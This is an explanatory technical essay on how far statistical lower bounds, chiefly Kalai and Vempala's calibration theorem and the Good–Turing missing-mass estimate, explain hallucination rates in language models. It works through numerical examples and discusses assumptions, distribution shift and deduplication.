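# How much of observed language model hallucination the statistical lower bounds explain

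## What do the lower bounds say about hallucination?

A large language model is a program fitted to a very large body of writing to assign probabilities to text, and it generates new text by drawing one word, or piece of a word, at a time. Much of what it writes is true, but it also produces plausible falsehoods, which are usually called hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

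Researchers have blamed hallucination on errors in the training text, outdated text, and models too small for what they have to store, among other causes. Kalai and Vempala (2024) added a purely statistical cause in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. They proved that a model whose probabilities match its training source well enough must produce falsehoods at some minimum rate, even if the training text contains no errors. They also proved that one can estimate this minimum by counting the facts that occur exactly once in the training text. The 2025 paper extended the result to questions and to models that may decline to answer. Both theorems give a minimum under stated conditions, which is different from a hallucination rate measured in a working chatbot, so comparing the two requires care about what the theorems guarantee.

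The lower bounds apply to base models. A base model is the product of pretraining, the first stage of building a chatbot, which adjusts the model to give high probability to the training text. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, and one of its aims is to reduce hallucination. Kalai and Vempala warn against reading their theorem as a proof that hallucination is inevitable, since post-training can sacrifice the property the theorem depends on.

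### Arbitrary facts and the missing mass

The theorems concern arbitrary facts, which can't be inferred from any rule or pattern, such as a stranger's birthday. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine et al., 2026) uses the publication year of *The Shining* as an example. Nothing about the novel implies that it was published in 1977, so a model must have seen the date somewhere to know it. Systematic facts, such as 572 being smaller than 120,523, can be inferred from a rule. A model can get this comparison right without having seen that pair of numbers, and Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about facts of this kind.

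We can treat the training text as a sample from a larger source, which also contains facts that are not in the sample. The missing mass is the probability that the next fact drawn from the source is one the training text never contained. We can't compute it directly because we can't see the whole source, but we can estimate it from the sample alone using a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953.

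Suppose a sample contains ten documents, each stating one person's birthday. Ana's appears in four, Ben's in three, and Cleo's, Dov's and Emi's in one each. Three of the ten documents state a birthday that appears only once, so the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is 3/10, or roughly a 30% chance that an eleventh document would state a birthday that none of the ten contained.

The once-seen facts carry information about unseen ones because an eleventh document stands in almost the same relation to the ten as a document removed at random does to the other nine. The other nine contain the removed document's fact if it is one of Ana's and Ben's seven documents, but not if it is one of the remaining three. The removed document is therefore new, relative to the rest, with probability exactly 3/10.

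The singleton rate, which Kalai and Vempala call the monofact estimate, is the number of facts seen exactly once divided by the number of training examples. In the village sample, three of the five distinct birthdays appear once, which is 60%, but the singleton rate is 30% because the denominator is the ten documents, not the five distinct birthdays. Informal summaries of the theorems often refer to the share of facts that appear once, which could mean either figure.

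The singleton rate is a very good estimate of the missing mass for large samples and a worthless one for tiny samples. Kalai and Vempala collect the known guarantees in an appendix. With 99% probability, the estimate and the true missing mass differ by at most 3√(ln 400 / n), where n is the number of documents and ln is the natural logarithm. For ten documents this bound is 2.3, which guarantees nothing because neither quantity can exceed 1. For a million documents it is 0.7 percentage points. The guarantee holds for any source, even one that states some facts far more often than others.

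### Calibration over statements

The other ingredient is calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days they give a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. Kalai and Vempala apply this idea to whole statements generated by text-generating programs.

Most earlier work looked at the probabilities of single tokens, the words or word pieces that a model emits one at a time. This approach doesn't work here because a fact can be phrased in many ways, and the probability of a particular next word has little to do with whether the fact is right. Kalai and Vempala point to trigram models, an old kind of language model that predicts each word from the previous two. Trigram models are calibrated token by token, and hallucination was never much of a problem with them because they mostly produce gibberish.

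They group statements by the probability, z, that the model gives them. They call the model calibrated if, in every group, the probabilities that the source gives to the statements average to z.

Two calibrated models can hallucinate at very different rates, as an invented example shows. Suppose the source produces only three statements, all true, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and there are 1,000 similar false statements that it never produces. A model with exactly the source's probabilities is calibrated and never hallucinates. Now suppose a second model's training sample contained only the first statement. The model gives that statement a probability of 0.5 and spreads the other 0.5 evenly over the remaining 1,002, because its sample does not distinguish them. It is also calibrated, since the source's average probability over those 1,002 statements is 0.5/1,002. But 1,000 of them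 are false, so the model hallucinates in 49.9% of its outputs, close to the missing mass of 50%.

Miscalibration measures the departure from this ideal. Replace the source's probabilities by their group averages, and find the set of statements on which the model and this averaged source disagree most. The size of that disagreement, a number between 0 and 1, is the miscalibration. If the second model shifted a tenth of its probability onto the one statement it had seen, giving it 0.6 and spreading only 0.4 over the rest, its miscalibration would be 0.1 and its hallucination rate would fall to 39.9%. Ten points of miscalibration bought ten points of accuracy, and the general theorem preserves this rate of exchange. (For real models, where hardly any two statements have exactly equal probability, Kalai and Vempala sort statements into bins of similar probability, each holding about the same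 share of the model's output. They concede that measuring miscalibration this way may be intractable outside artificial settings in which every fact has one standard wording.)

Calibration is a weak demand in one respect. A model that gives every conceivable statement the same probability satisfies it perfectly, and is useless.

### The Kalai–Vempala bound

The simplest form of the theorem, their Corollary 1, reads:

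hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 3R/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ) / n)

The hallucination rate here is the share of the model's unprompted outputs that contain a false statement of the arbitrary kind. This version does not involve refusals. R is the ratio of true statements to false ones among all plausible statements of that kind, and n is the number of training documents. δ is the probability that the guarantee fails, which is chosen in advance and is 0.01 for 99% confidence. This probability is over the random draw of the source and the training text. The inequality holds for any training method and architecture.

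Take a singleton rate of 0.20, a miscalibration of 0.05, a million documents, 99% confidence, and a million false statements for every true one.

| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| Singleton rate | 0.2000 |
| Miscalibration | −0.0500 |
| True-to-false term, 3R/δ | −0.0003 |
| Sampling term, √(6 ln(6/δ) / n) | −0.0062 |
| Floor | 0.1435 |

After all the subtractions, the theorem guarantees a minimum hallucination rate, or floor, of about 14.3% in this case (14.35% from the exact formula, 14.27% with the rounded constants in the paper's introduction). Nearly all of the loss comes from miscalibration. With a billion documents, the sampling term would shrink to 0.02 percentage points and the floor would be just under 15%.

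If the miscalibration is as large as the singleton rate, the lower bound on the hallucination rate is zero or negative, so the theorem doesn't rule out a model that never hallucinates. Such models must be possible because they are easy to build. For example, a program could output a randomly chosen training document every time. It would give no probability to facts outside its training text, while the source gives them the whole missing mass. The program's miscalibration would therefore be at least as large as the missing mass, and subtracting it would leave no positive lower bound.

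Kalai and Vempala also show that the bound applies separately to different kinds of fact. Applying it to ten kinds at once lowers the bound only slightly, to 14.0% for a kind with the numbers in the table. They use this to explain why models should hallucinate much more on some subjects than others. Posts about who ate what for lunch are mostly one-offs, and if half of them state a fact that appears nowhere else, a calibrated model should fabricate about half of the lunch reports it generates. Authors and publishers advertise books and articles, however, so a typical title appears in many places and the singleton rate for titles should be low. Kalai and Vempala note that the bound therefore gives little or no reason to expect invented references. Models have been notorious for inventing them anyway, and the paper suggests limited capacity as a possible cause.

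### Why the bound holds

The first of the proof's three steps uses the Good–Turing estimate. The total probability of the unseen statements under the source, called the missing mass, is close to the singleton rate. The sampling term in the formula accounts for the possible gap between the two.

The second step relates this probability to the model's. A calibrated model matches the group-averaged source, so it must give the unseen statements, taken together, about as much probability as the source does. Miscalibration can lower this total by at most the amount of miscalibration. Averaging can also shift some probability from unseen statements to seen ones when a group contains both. Kalai and Vempala show that the expected shift is at most R, provided that all unseen statements have the same expected probability under the source.

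The model must therefore produce statements that its training text did not contain, and the third step shows that nearly all of these are false. The model's probabilities are fixed after training. By assumption, nothing in the training text makes one unseen statement likelier to be true than another, so each has the same chance of being true, which is at most R. However the model spreads its probability over these statements, the expected share on true ones is therefore also at most R. As Uzunoglu and colleagues point out, this step leaves a model almost no room to discover anything, because under these assumptions it can produce an unseen truth only by luck, at odds of a million to one.

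The leak and the lucky hits together come to 2R on average. Kalai and Vempala use Markov's inequality to turn this average into a bound that holds with high probability. Under the inequality, a nonnegative quantity exceeds k times its average with probability at most 1/k. This step introduces the division by δ and makes the true-to-false term 3R/δ.

The bound depends on the condition in the second step more than one might guess. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, set out what happens without it. If unseen statements have the same chance of being true but may differ in expected probability, the true-to-false term grows in proportion to the number of documents, and the bound becomes empty once that number approaches the ratio of unseen statements to facts. The example above has a million documents and a ratio of a million to one, so the bound would already be empty.

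### Questions and "I don't know"

People mostly use language models by asking them things, and a model can decline to answer. The 2025 paper covers both. In its setting each training example consists of a prompt and a response. For every prompt there is one correct answer, which chance picked from a list of possible answers, and the training text gives that answer some of the time and "I don't know" the rest of the time. A prompt counts towards the singleton rate if the training text answers it exactly once, and "I don't know" responses do not count as answers. The bound, Theorem 2 in the paper, holds with a probability of at least 99%:

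error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − miscalibration

W is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any prompt, and N is the number of training examples. The error rate is the share of all responses that are wrong, where "I don't know" counts as a response but never as a wrong one. The second term contains a 2 because each prompt has two acceptable responses, the correct answer and "I don't know".

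For birthdays, which have 364 wrong answers each, a singleton rate of 0.20 and no miscalibration give a lower bound of 0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.1179, or about 7.7%, with a million training examples. At 100 million examples, the third term falls to 0.0146 and the bound rises to 18.0%. Below roughly 330,000 examples, the bound is negative. Horokh and Rizzo (2026) write the bound as the singleton rate minus a "small term" in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture that Kalai gave at MIT. That description is fair for web-sized training sets, but with a million examples the corrections add up to more than half of the singleton rate.

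The older formula has a much smaller sampling term than the newer one, 0.6 points against 11.8 at a million documents, but it gives no useful bound for birthdays. With one true date to 364 false ones, its 3R/δ term is 0.82, or 82 points, which is larger than any plausible singleton rate. The newer formula subtracts only half a point for the same ratio.

The new theorem also uses a simpler definition of miscalibration. Rather than comparing the model and the training source group by group, it uses a single threshold, 1/W. Miscalibration is the difference between how often the model and the source produce responses to which the model gives a probability above that threshold. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining should make this difference small. Suppose we multiply the probabilities of all the responses above the threshold by a common factor, then rescale all probabilities to sum to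 1. The rate at which the training loss changes with this factor, at a factor of 1, equals the miscalibration. If it is not zero, slightly raising or lowering the factor would reduce the loss, so training has not reached a minimum. The argument applies to base models trained on this loss, but how closely real models conform to it is an empirical question.

The lower bound on hallucination still holds if the training text is free of errors and full of honest admissions of ignorance. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of the paper published in *Nature*, proves the bound (now numbered Theorem 3) for error-free text with any number of these abstentions. Abstentions in the text do lower the singleton rate, because they add to N without adding answered prompts. But a calibrated model abstains only as often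 as its training text does, and it must answer the rest of the time.

The theorem follows from a more general result that isn't specific to arbitrary facts. The result uses a test in which half of the items are valid statements from the training source and half are random errors, and a classifier must tell them apart. Any language model can serve as the classifier if a statement is called valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1 divided by the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's error rate when it generates text is at least twice its error rate on this test, minus the ratio of valid statements to errors and minus the miscalibration. Horokh and Rizzo apply the inequality to some extreme models. A perfect copy of the source generates no errors and makes almost no mistakes on the test. A model that only produces "I don't know" also generates no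 errors but fails to recognise nearly every valid statement, and its miscalibration is just large enough to bring the bound down to zero. The result for arbitrary facts comes from prompts whose answers are missing from the training text. Since the text holds no information about those answers, they can be treated as if they were picked at random after training. The classifier is then right half of the time on average on these prompts, whatever it does. They therefore add half of the missing mass to its error rate on the test, which the inequality doubles to the full missing mass.

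### Facts seen once and facts never seen

The *Nature* paper illustrates its bound with birthdays. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, it states, "pretrained models should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts". The theorem does not imply that the birthdays a model gets wrong are the ones it saw only once, although the example is easy to read that way.

To prove that a calibrated model can come close to the lower bound, the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* constructs one that memorises every answer in the training text, including those that appear only once, and reproduces them without error. For prompts whose answers are not in the text, the model abstains as often as the source would and otherwise picks one of the possible answers at random. All of its mistakes are therefore about facts it never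 saw. In the village of ten documents, it would always give the correct birthdays for Cleo, Dov and Emi, but it would make mistakes about people who appear in none of the documents.

The formula uses once-seen facts only because they can be counted. Nobody can count the facts missing from a training set by looking through it, so the singleton rate stands in for that count. If each of the ten village documents were copied, the sample would have twenty documents and no fact that appears exactly once. The singleton rate would then be zero, but the chance that the next fresh document brings a new birthday would not change. The estimate is valid only for independent draws from the source, and the copies are not independent draws.

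This affects what could count as evidence for the theorem. If a base model makes many errors on facts that appeared once in its training text, that result neither follows from the bound nor contradicts it. Those errors would need another explanation, such as a failure to store or retrieve what the text contained. A test of the bound has to examine what the model produces when it goes beyond its training text, and it has to weight prompts by how often they occur in the source. A 20% floor applies to the share of responses that are wrong, not to the share of people the model gets wrong.

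### The assumptions

Both theorems rest on simplifications that their authors state openly. Where the two differ, the list gives both versions.

1. The training examples are independent draws from a single source, and the source does not change over time.
2. The training text contains no falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala build this into their definition of truth, as Das and Srivastava explain: a fact is whatever the source can produce, so for a model trained on a sample of Wikipedia, a hallucination is any statement that does not occur in Wikipedia.
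3. Each document contains at most one fact. In the 2025 version each prompt has exactly one correct answer, and there is one way to write it.
4. Plausible false statements far outnumber true ones. In the 2025 version it is enough that every prompt has many possible wrong answers.
5. The training text offers no clue about what it leaves out. For Kalai and Vempala this means that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and have the same expected probability under the source. Facts may still differ greatly in how often the source mentions them, as long as nothing reveals in advance which ones are popular. A relaxed version lets some unseen statements be up to r times as likely as the average one, and multiplies the true-to-false term by r. In the 2025 version, chance picks the correct answer to each prompt, with equal odds for every possible answer and independently of all other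 prompts.
6. The 2024 theorem has the model generate text without any prompt. In the 2025 theorem there are prompts, and those the model has to answer come from the same distribution as those in the training text.
7. "I don't know" is always an acceptable response, and the training text gives it with a fixed probability for each prompt. This one belongs to the 2025 theorem alone.

Calibration is not on the list. Both inequalities hold for calibrated and uncalibrated models alike, and simply subtract whatever miscalibration a model has.

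## Do the bounds predict a rate or only a minimum?

Since both formulas subtract miscalibration, a perfectly calibrated model has the highest floor. But the formula contains a "≥", so it gives only a minimum, and a calibrated model can hallucinate at any rate from the floor to nearly 100%. The bound therefore doesn't predict that a calibrated model hallucinates at about the rate of the missing mass. Kalai and Vempala encourage that reading in their abstract, where they call the probability of a hallucination "close to the fraction of facts that occur exactly once", and Das and Srivastava summarise the result the same way.

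### A calibrated model at the floor

Kalai and Vempala constructed a model whose hallucination rate barely exceeds the lower bound, to show that nobody could prove a much higher bound. The model has a list of all plausible statements. With a probability equal to the singleton rate, it outputs a random statement from the list that is not in its training text. Otherwise it outputs a random fact from its training text. In the village of ten documents, where the singleton rate is 30%, it would state each of the five known birthdays 14% of the time and output statements that no document contains the other 30% of the time.

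Kalai and Vempala's model gives every statement in its training text the same probability, and every unseen statement another. To be calibrated, it only has to give the unseen statements the same total probability as the source does, which is called the missing mass. It gives them the singleton rate instead, so its miscalibration is no larger than the error of the Good–Turing estimate, which is tiny for large samples. Its hallucination rate can't exceed the singleton rate, because it produces unseen statements no more often than that. Kalai and Vempala concede that the model is neither efficient nor a good language model. For example, it mentions a fact that appeared a thousand times in training no more often than one that appeared once.

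The counterpart for questions is the memorising model described earlier, which guesses only where its training text has no answer. It is exactly calibrated, and Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≤ singleton rate − singleton rate/(M + 1) + 13/√N

M is the largest number of wrong answers available for any prompt. For birthdays with a singleton rate of 0.20, the upper bound is 21.2% with a million training examples and 20.1% with 100 million. The corresponding lower bounds were 7.7% and 18.0%. With 100 million examples, the lowest error rate a calibrated model can reliably reach is therefore between 18.0% and 20.1%, so a better proof could raise the lower bound by at most about two percentage points.

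Each of these upper bounds applies to one specially built model. They show how low a calibrated model's hallucination rate can be, but don't limit how high it can be.

### Calibrated models far above the floor

The uniform distribution is the calibrated but useless model mentioned earlier, which gives every plausible statement the same probability. If there are a million false statements for every true one, it hallucinates in 99.9999% of its outputs. It also passes the 2025 paper's simpler test. A birthday question has 366 possible responses (365 dates and "I don't know"), so each gets a probability of 1/366. None exceeds the threshold of 1/364, so there are no responses above it on which the model and the source could differ, and the miscalibration is zero even though the model is wrong 99.5% of the time.

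Many calibrated models lie between these extremes. We can divide the statements into groups in any way and give each statement the average of the probabilities that the source gives to the statements in its group, and the resulting model will always be calibrated in the 2024 sense. The model is a copy of the source when every statement has its own group, and the uniform distribution when all the statements share one.

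The table applies this recipe to the previous section's example. The source produces three true statements with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the training sample contains only the first, and there are 1,000 similar falsehoods. All four models are exactly calibrated, and the missing mass is 50% for each.

| Model | Innovation rate | Probability given to unseen truths | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
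| Copy of the source | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Seen statement alone, all others grouped | 50% | 0.1% | 49.9% |
| Seen statement grouped with one falsehood, all others grouped | 75% | 0.1% | 74.9% |
| Uniform distribution | 99.9% | 0.2% | 99.7% |

The innovation rate is the probability that a model assigns to statements absent from its training data, true or false. A learner could arrive at the copy of the source only by luck, because nothing in the sample identifies the two missing truths. It could arrive at the other three models without that luck, and their hallucination rates range from the missing mass to nearly 100%.

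Training would never produce a uniform model, because its predictions are so poor, but good prediction doesn't determine the hallucination rate either. Pretraining minimises a loss that we can measure as the average number of bits needed to encode a statement from the source using the model's probabilities. In the example, the loss is 10.0 bits for the uniform model, 6.5 for the model that confuses the seen statement with one falsehood, and 6.0 for the model that distinguishes them. The last two losses differ by only half a bit, although the models' hallucination rates differ by 25 percentage points.

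Conversely, Kalai and Vempala show that any model that hallucinates can be changed to do so rarely with little increase in loss. Their modified model outputs the word "yay" 99% of the time and otherwise does what the original did. It hallucinates in less than 1% of its outputs, and its loss is higher by at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits per document, which is small for a long document. They leave open whether one could derive a hallucination rate from predictive accuracy alone.

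### What makes up the hallucination rate

If the training text contains no errors, a model's output either repeats a statement from the text, which is true, or is new. Some new statements may also be true. The hallucination rate is therefore the innovation rate minus the probability given to unseen truths, a step that Kalai and Vempala use in their proof. Adding and subtracting the missing mass gives:

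hallucination rate = missing mass + (innovation rate − missing mass) − probability given to unseen truths

This equation is simple arithmetic and holds for every model, calibrated or not. For the model in the table that confuses the seen statement with a falsehood, it gives 50 + 25 − 0.1 = 74.9.

The bounds concern the first term. Their assumptions make the last term negligible for any model that has to learn from the sample. Miscalibration limits how far the bracket can fall below zero, apart from a small loss due to averaging, but the bounds don't limit how far it can rise above zero. If a model's hallucination rate exceeds the missing mass, the excess must have another cause.

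Kalai and colleagues describe a case in which the whole error rate is excess, although they use it for a different purpose. Their two example sentences are "She lost it and was completely out of her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of his mind". A trigram model uses only the words "out of" to pick the next word, so it must give "her" the same probability in both sentences. If the two openings are equally common, half of its completions are wrong, whatever that probability is. Suppose the training text contains both sentences thousands of times and the model gives each ending 50%. Nothing is missing from the training text, and the model is perfectly calibrated, because endings it gives 50% are right half of the time. Its error rate is still 50% because it is too simple to represent the text it was trained on.

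The bracket is zero, and the prediction correct, if training could have raised or lowered the probability of all training facts by a common factor and no such change would reduce the loss on fresh text from the source. The model then states training facts exactly as often as the source does, and its innovation rate equals the missing mass. This follows from the rescaling argument that Kalai and colleagues use for their threshold, which works for any set of statements, including the set of all training facts.

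Both conditions can fail. Training minimises the loss on the training text, which contains none of the unseen statements, so a model that fits this text too closely will produce too few statements that aren't in it. A model that can't distinguish the training facts from similar falsehoods can't adjust their probabilities separately, so it may produce too many. "Roughly the missing mass" is therefore a reasonable guess for a model that stores everything in its training text and fits the source well, but it doesn't follow from calibration.

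### Innovation with and without calibration

Das and Srivastava concluded, within Kalai and Vempala's framework, that innovation matters more to hallucination than calibration does. A model innovates if it gives any probability to statements unseen in training. A model that hallucinates must innovate, since the framework assumes that everything in the training text is true. Das and Srivastava proved that the converse nearly holds. A model that innovates hallucinates with probability at least 1 − K/U, where K is the largest number of facts the source can contain and U is the number of unseen statements.

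The proof needs little more than the third step of Kalai and Vempala's argument, that any given unseen statement is true with probability at most K/U. With a million facts and a trillion unseen statements, this bound is one in a million. Das and Srivastava call innovation an "almost characterization" of hallucination because a model's new statements could still all happen to be true.

This proof does not use calibration, which matters only because it forces a model to innovate, meaning to produce statements it has not seen. If the source has any missing mass, some unseen fact has a positive probability under the source. An exactly calibrated model gives each statement the average source probability of its group, so it gives that fact a positive probability too. In this framework, a model can avoid hallucination only if it stops producing unseen statements, so losing calibration helps only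 if it has that effect.

They also proved two lower bounds on the rate. For any δ larger than K/U, the following holds with a probability of at least 1 − δ:

hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(δU))

With the same million facts and trillion statements, and 99% confidence, the factor is 0.9999, so a model that innovates in 20% of its outputs hallucinates in at least 19.998% of them. The other bound holds with a higher probability, 1 − K/U, but its minimum is only the innovation rate divided by K + 1, or about one output in five million here. It holds because a model that spreads its guesses widely gets most of them wrong, since truths are rare, and a model that concentrates them on one statement has almost certainly picked a false one.

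These results are most useful where the older bound becomes uninformative, which happens for large training sets if unseen statements may differ in expected probability (see the previous section). Das and Srivastava's bounds don't depend on the number of documents, so under their assumptions more data does not lower the minimum amount of hallucination for a model that keeps innovating at the same rate.

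The gain is much smaller when innovation is translated back into missing mass. The new floor is the missing mass divided by K + 1, minus both 1/(δU) and the miscalibration. The division is needed because the new bound drops the assumption about expected probabilities. Without that assumption, a single unseen fact could hold the entire missing mass, and a calibrated model could group that fact with K seen ones, leaving it only a 1/(K + 1) share. For a million facts and a missing mass of 20%, the floor is again about one output in five million, and a miscalibration of the same size would erase it. The floor establishes that some hallucination must occur where the older bound establishes nothing, but it is far too low to account for any measured rate.

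The innovation rate is easier to measure than the missing mass, because anyone with the training data can check which outputs are not in it. Das and Srivastava measured it for n-gram models, which predict each word from the previous n − 1 words. They sampled the training text from a set of 10,000 artificial biographies. Every statement that the models invented was false, so the innovation rate equaled the hallucination rate. Models with n of 4 or more rarely invented statements. The missing mass can't explain why they differed from models with smaller n, because it depends only on the source and the sample.

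Das and Srivastava also trained models on 2,350 customer reviews, and again the hallucination rate closely followed the innovation rate. But a human and four language models judged only whether each output could be a review. A fluent review of an invented meal would pass, so the experiment measured garbled text more than falsehood. Das and Srivastava say it is unclear whether the relationship persists in modern language models.

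### From a minimum to an explanation

A proof that a model must hallucinate sometimes is weaker than a proof that it must do so in at least 15% of its outputs. Both set only a minimum, so neither explains why a particular model hallucinates in 40% of its outputs.

A debate about a different theorem shows how much these claims can differ. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) proved that every language model that runs on a computer must hallucinate, whatever its architecture, training data or prompts. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) proved a slightly stronger version, in which there is a set of correct answers on which every such model fails for infinitely many questions. The proof, which uses nothing about language or training, lists all possible programs, reserves infinitely many questions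 for each, and sets the correct answer to each reserved question to something that its program does not output.

Suzuki and colleagues then proved that this can coexist with a hallucination rate as close to zero as one likes, because an infinite set of questions can have a tiny total probability. If people ask question 1 half of the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, and so on, then the infinitely many questions from number 21 onwards make up only about one in a million of those asked. A model that fails on all of these questions but no others would rarely hallucinate.

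Their proof uses a program that memorises the question–answer pairs in an error-free training set and returns an empty string for any other question. It can fail only on a question it has not stored. The probability of meeting such a question shrinks to zero as the training set grows, whatever the correct answers are and however often people ask each question. But the training set may have to be enormous. With a 27-character alphabet, their formula gives more than 10³⁰ examples just to cover questions of up to 20 characters, and they show that a much smaller set would not be enough without further assumptions about language. They use the program to rebut the claim that computability theory explains practical errors, and don't recommend building it. They conclude that if hallucination is a practical problem, the cause must lie in the data or the algorithm.

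This does not refute Kalai and Vempala. Suzuki and colleagues set that theorem aside because, they say, it concerns training data whose distribution differs from that of the real world. That description is imprecise. Kalai and Vempala assume that the training documents are independent draws from the same source on which they judge the model, so the data fall short of the source only because the sample is finite. The two results fit together well. The probability that the memorising program has not stored a question is a missing mass, and as it shrinks, so does Kalai and Vempala's lower bound. A large missing mass in a finite training set is the kind of cause that Suzuki and colleagues say one should look for in the data.

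*Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) replies that Suzuki and colleagues' result presupposes a closed world, in which the training distribution adequately represents the situations the model will meet. The paper argues that in an open world no finite past can guarantee correct answers in an infinite future, so hallucination is inevitable again. The objection to the closed-world assumption is fair, but we can't infer from the lack of a guarantee how often a model will be wrong.

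Kalai and Vempala's theorem gives a number, so it comes closer to an explanation than the results from computability theory. Suppose a base model hallucinates in 40% of its outputs on some kind of fact, and the theorem's lower bound, given the model's miscalibration, is 15%. If the assumptions hold, no change of architecture or training method could reliably bring the rate below 15% while the training text and the miscalibration stay the same. Missing facts might also cause some of the other 25 points, or none of them. Kalai and Vempala say they study only one statistical source of hallucination and that there are many others.

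Even a measured rate equal to the missing mass would not show that missing facts cause the hallucinations, because the bracket in the identity is a net figure. A model could stay within the topics in its training text but get facts from that text wrong in 20% of its outputs. If the missing mass were also 20%, the bracket would be zero and the prediction would match the measured rate, even though none of the errors came from missing facts and supplying those facts would not remove any of them. Testing whether missing facts cause a model's hallucinations requires changing how many are missing, keeping the rest of the training the same, and seeing whether the rate changes.

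## What changes when people's questions differ from the training text?

The missing mass weights each fact absent from the training text by how often the source would state it, but chatbot users may ask about facts in different proportions. The bounds avoid this problem by assuming that training examples and test prompts are all drawn independently from one fixed source. Real text and real users violate every part of this assumption, and some violations raise the hallucination rate while others lower it.

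### Reweighting the missing mass

Suppose facts absent from the training text account for 5% of the source's probability but 30% of users' questions. Suppose also that the memorising model described earlier, which guesses only at birthdays it has not seen, never abstains. The table shows how often it is wrong on three sets of birthday questions.

| Questions come from | Share about unseen facts | Error rate |
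|---|---|---|
| The training source | 5% | 5.0% |
| Users | 30% | 29.9% |
| A quiz on famous people | 0% | 0% |

All three rows have the same model, training text and singleton rate. For users, the relevant missing mass is 30%. We get it by multiplying the source's probability for each unseen fact by a ratio and adding the results. The ratio is how often users ask about the fact divided by how often the source mentions it. In this example it averages 6 for unseen facts and about 0.74 for seen ones.

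If we know these ratios, we can adjust the Good–Turing estimate by counting each once-seen fact as its ratio instead of as 1. In the village of ten documents, suppose people ask about villagers like Cleo, Dov and Emi twice as often as the documents mention them. The estimate is then (2 + 2 + 2)/10, or 60% instead of 30%. This doesn't work for facts that users ask about but the source never states. A developer with a sample of real questions can more simply look for each answer in the training text. The share of answers that aren't there estimates the users' missing mass directly.

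The general inequality of Kalai and colleagues, which relates a model's errors to those of a classifier, holds for any distribution of prompts, including users' questions. But applying it to users' questions requires measuring miscalibration on those questions, and the argument that training makes miscalibration small applies only to the training source. Suppose the model in the table said "I don't know" whenever it had not seen the answer. Its miscalibration on the source would be only 5 points, because unseen facts make up 5% of the source's probability, yet its error rate for users would fall from 29.9% to zero.

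### Does a mismatch raise errors?

Kalai and colleagues concede that assuming matching prompts is unrealistic, but add, and repeat in the *Nature* version, that "even higher error rates may be expected when the assumption fails". The theorem does not imply this. In the example above, the mismatch multiplies the error rate by six for users and removes all errors from the quiz. Country capitals are a real case like the quiz. Kalai and colleagues point out that most capitals appear many times in training data, so the singleton rate is about zero and models rarely get them wrong.

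The remark resembles their sounder argument about errors in the training text. Error-free text is the easiest case for a learner, so a minimum that holds there should also hold for messier text. But prompts from the training source are not the easiest case, because a set of prompts whose answers the text repeats thousands of times is easier.

Kalai and Vempala also suggested that mismatched prompts may make hallucination more likely, but an appendix to their paper describes effects in both directions. If the prompts already contain the facts, the model may not need to state any others. In the extreme case, the prompts are complete documents, and a model that adds nothing to them never hallucinates. At the other extreme, every prompt could be the one a given model handles worst. Many ordinary prompts supply their own facts. Someone who pastes in a report and asks for a summary doesn't depend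 on what the training text contained about its subject, although the model can still misread the report.

Training fits a model to the prompts in its training text, and nothing ensures that it will do equally well on unfamiliar ones. Kalai and colleagues list this problem, called distribution shift, as a separate cause of error. Their example is the question of whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, which may be rare in training text and may mislead some models. Unfamiliar wording can therefore raise the error rate even on questions a model could otherwise answer correctly.

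So the remark may be true of real users, but it depends on what they ask. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a suite of factuality tests, offers a little evidence that they often ask easy questions. Its builders started with questions that many users had shown interest in, and the paper reports that this tends to produce "highly popular (and therefore easier) topics". But requiring that many users share an interest itself favours popular topics. The method would miss a question that only one person asks, such as one about a relative whose death date appeared in a single obituary, and missing facts probably matter most for such questions.

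### Copied pages and deduplication

Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that real training data contains duplicates. Copying every document once reduces the singleton rate to zero, and partial copying also distorts it. For example, suppose a million independent documents contain 200,000 facts that appear once. Copying a random half of the documents leaves about 100,000 such facts among 1.5 million documents, so the singleton rate falls from 20% to 6.7%, while the missing mass is still about 20%. If the copied documents all state facts that were already common, the rate falls only to 13.3%, because only the denominator changes.

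Copies lower the estimate of the missing mass, but they leave the actual missing mass higher than it would be with an equally large set of independent documents. The 1.5 million documents contain no more facts than the original million, whereas 1.5 million independent documents would have covered more of the source.

Developers try to remove duplicates before training, which Kalai and Vempala mention when they consider whether any fact could appear only once in a collection as large as the web. Removing exact copies restores the original sample and makes the estimate valid again. Removing too much causes the opposite error. If a filter kept one document for each birthday in the village, Ana's four independent mentions would become one, as would Ben's three. Five documents would remain, each with a birthday that appears once, and the singleton rate would be 100% although the missing mass is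 about 30%. The 100% would instead be the probability that the next document to pass the filter contains a new birthday, because the filter rejects repeats. Filters that compare wording instead of facts remove less. They keep both documents when two writers phrase a fact differently, but may delete one of two independent pages that follow the same template.

Independence can fail even without copies. Suppose an official register is the only document that gives the founding dates of a country's 1,000 municipalities. Each date appears once, so the singleton rate is 100%, even though no date is missing. The reverse happens in news when a hundred outlets rewrite one agency report. Its facts appear a hundred times, although none of them would be in the text if the agency had not sent a reporter. Counting once-seen facts can therefore overstate or understate the missing mass, depending on how documents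 were written and collected.

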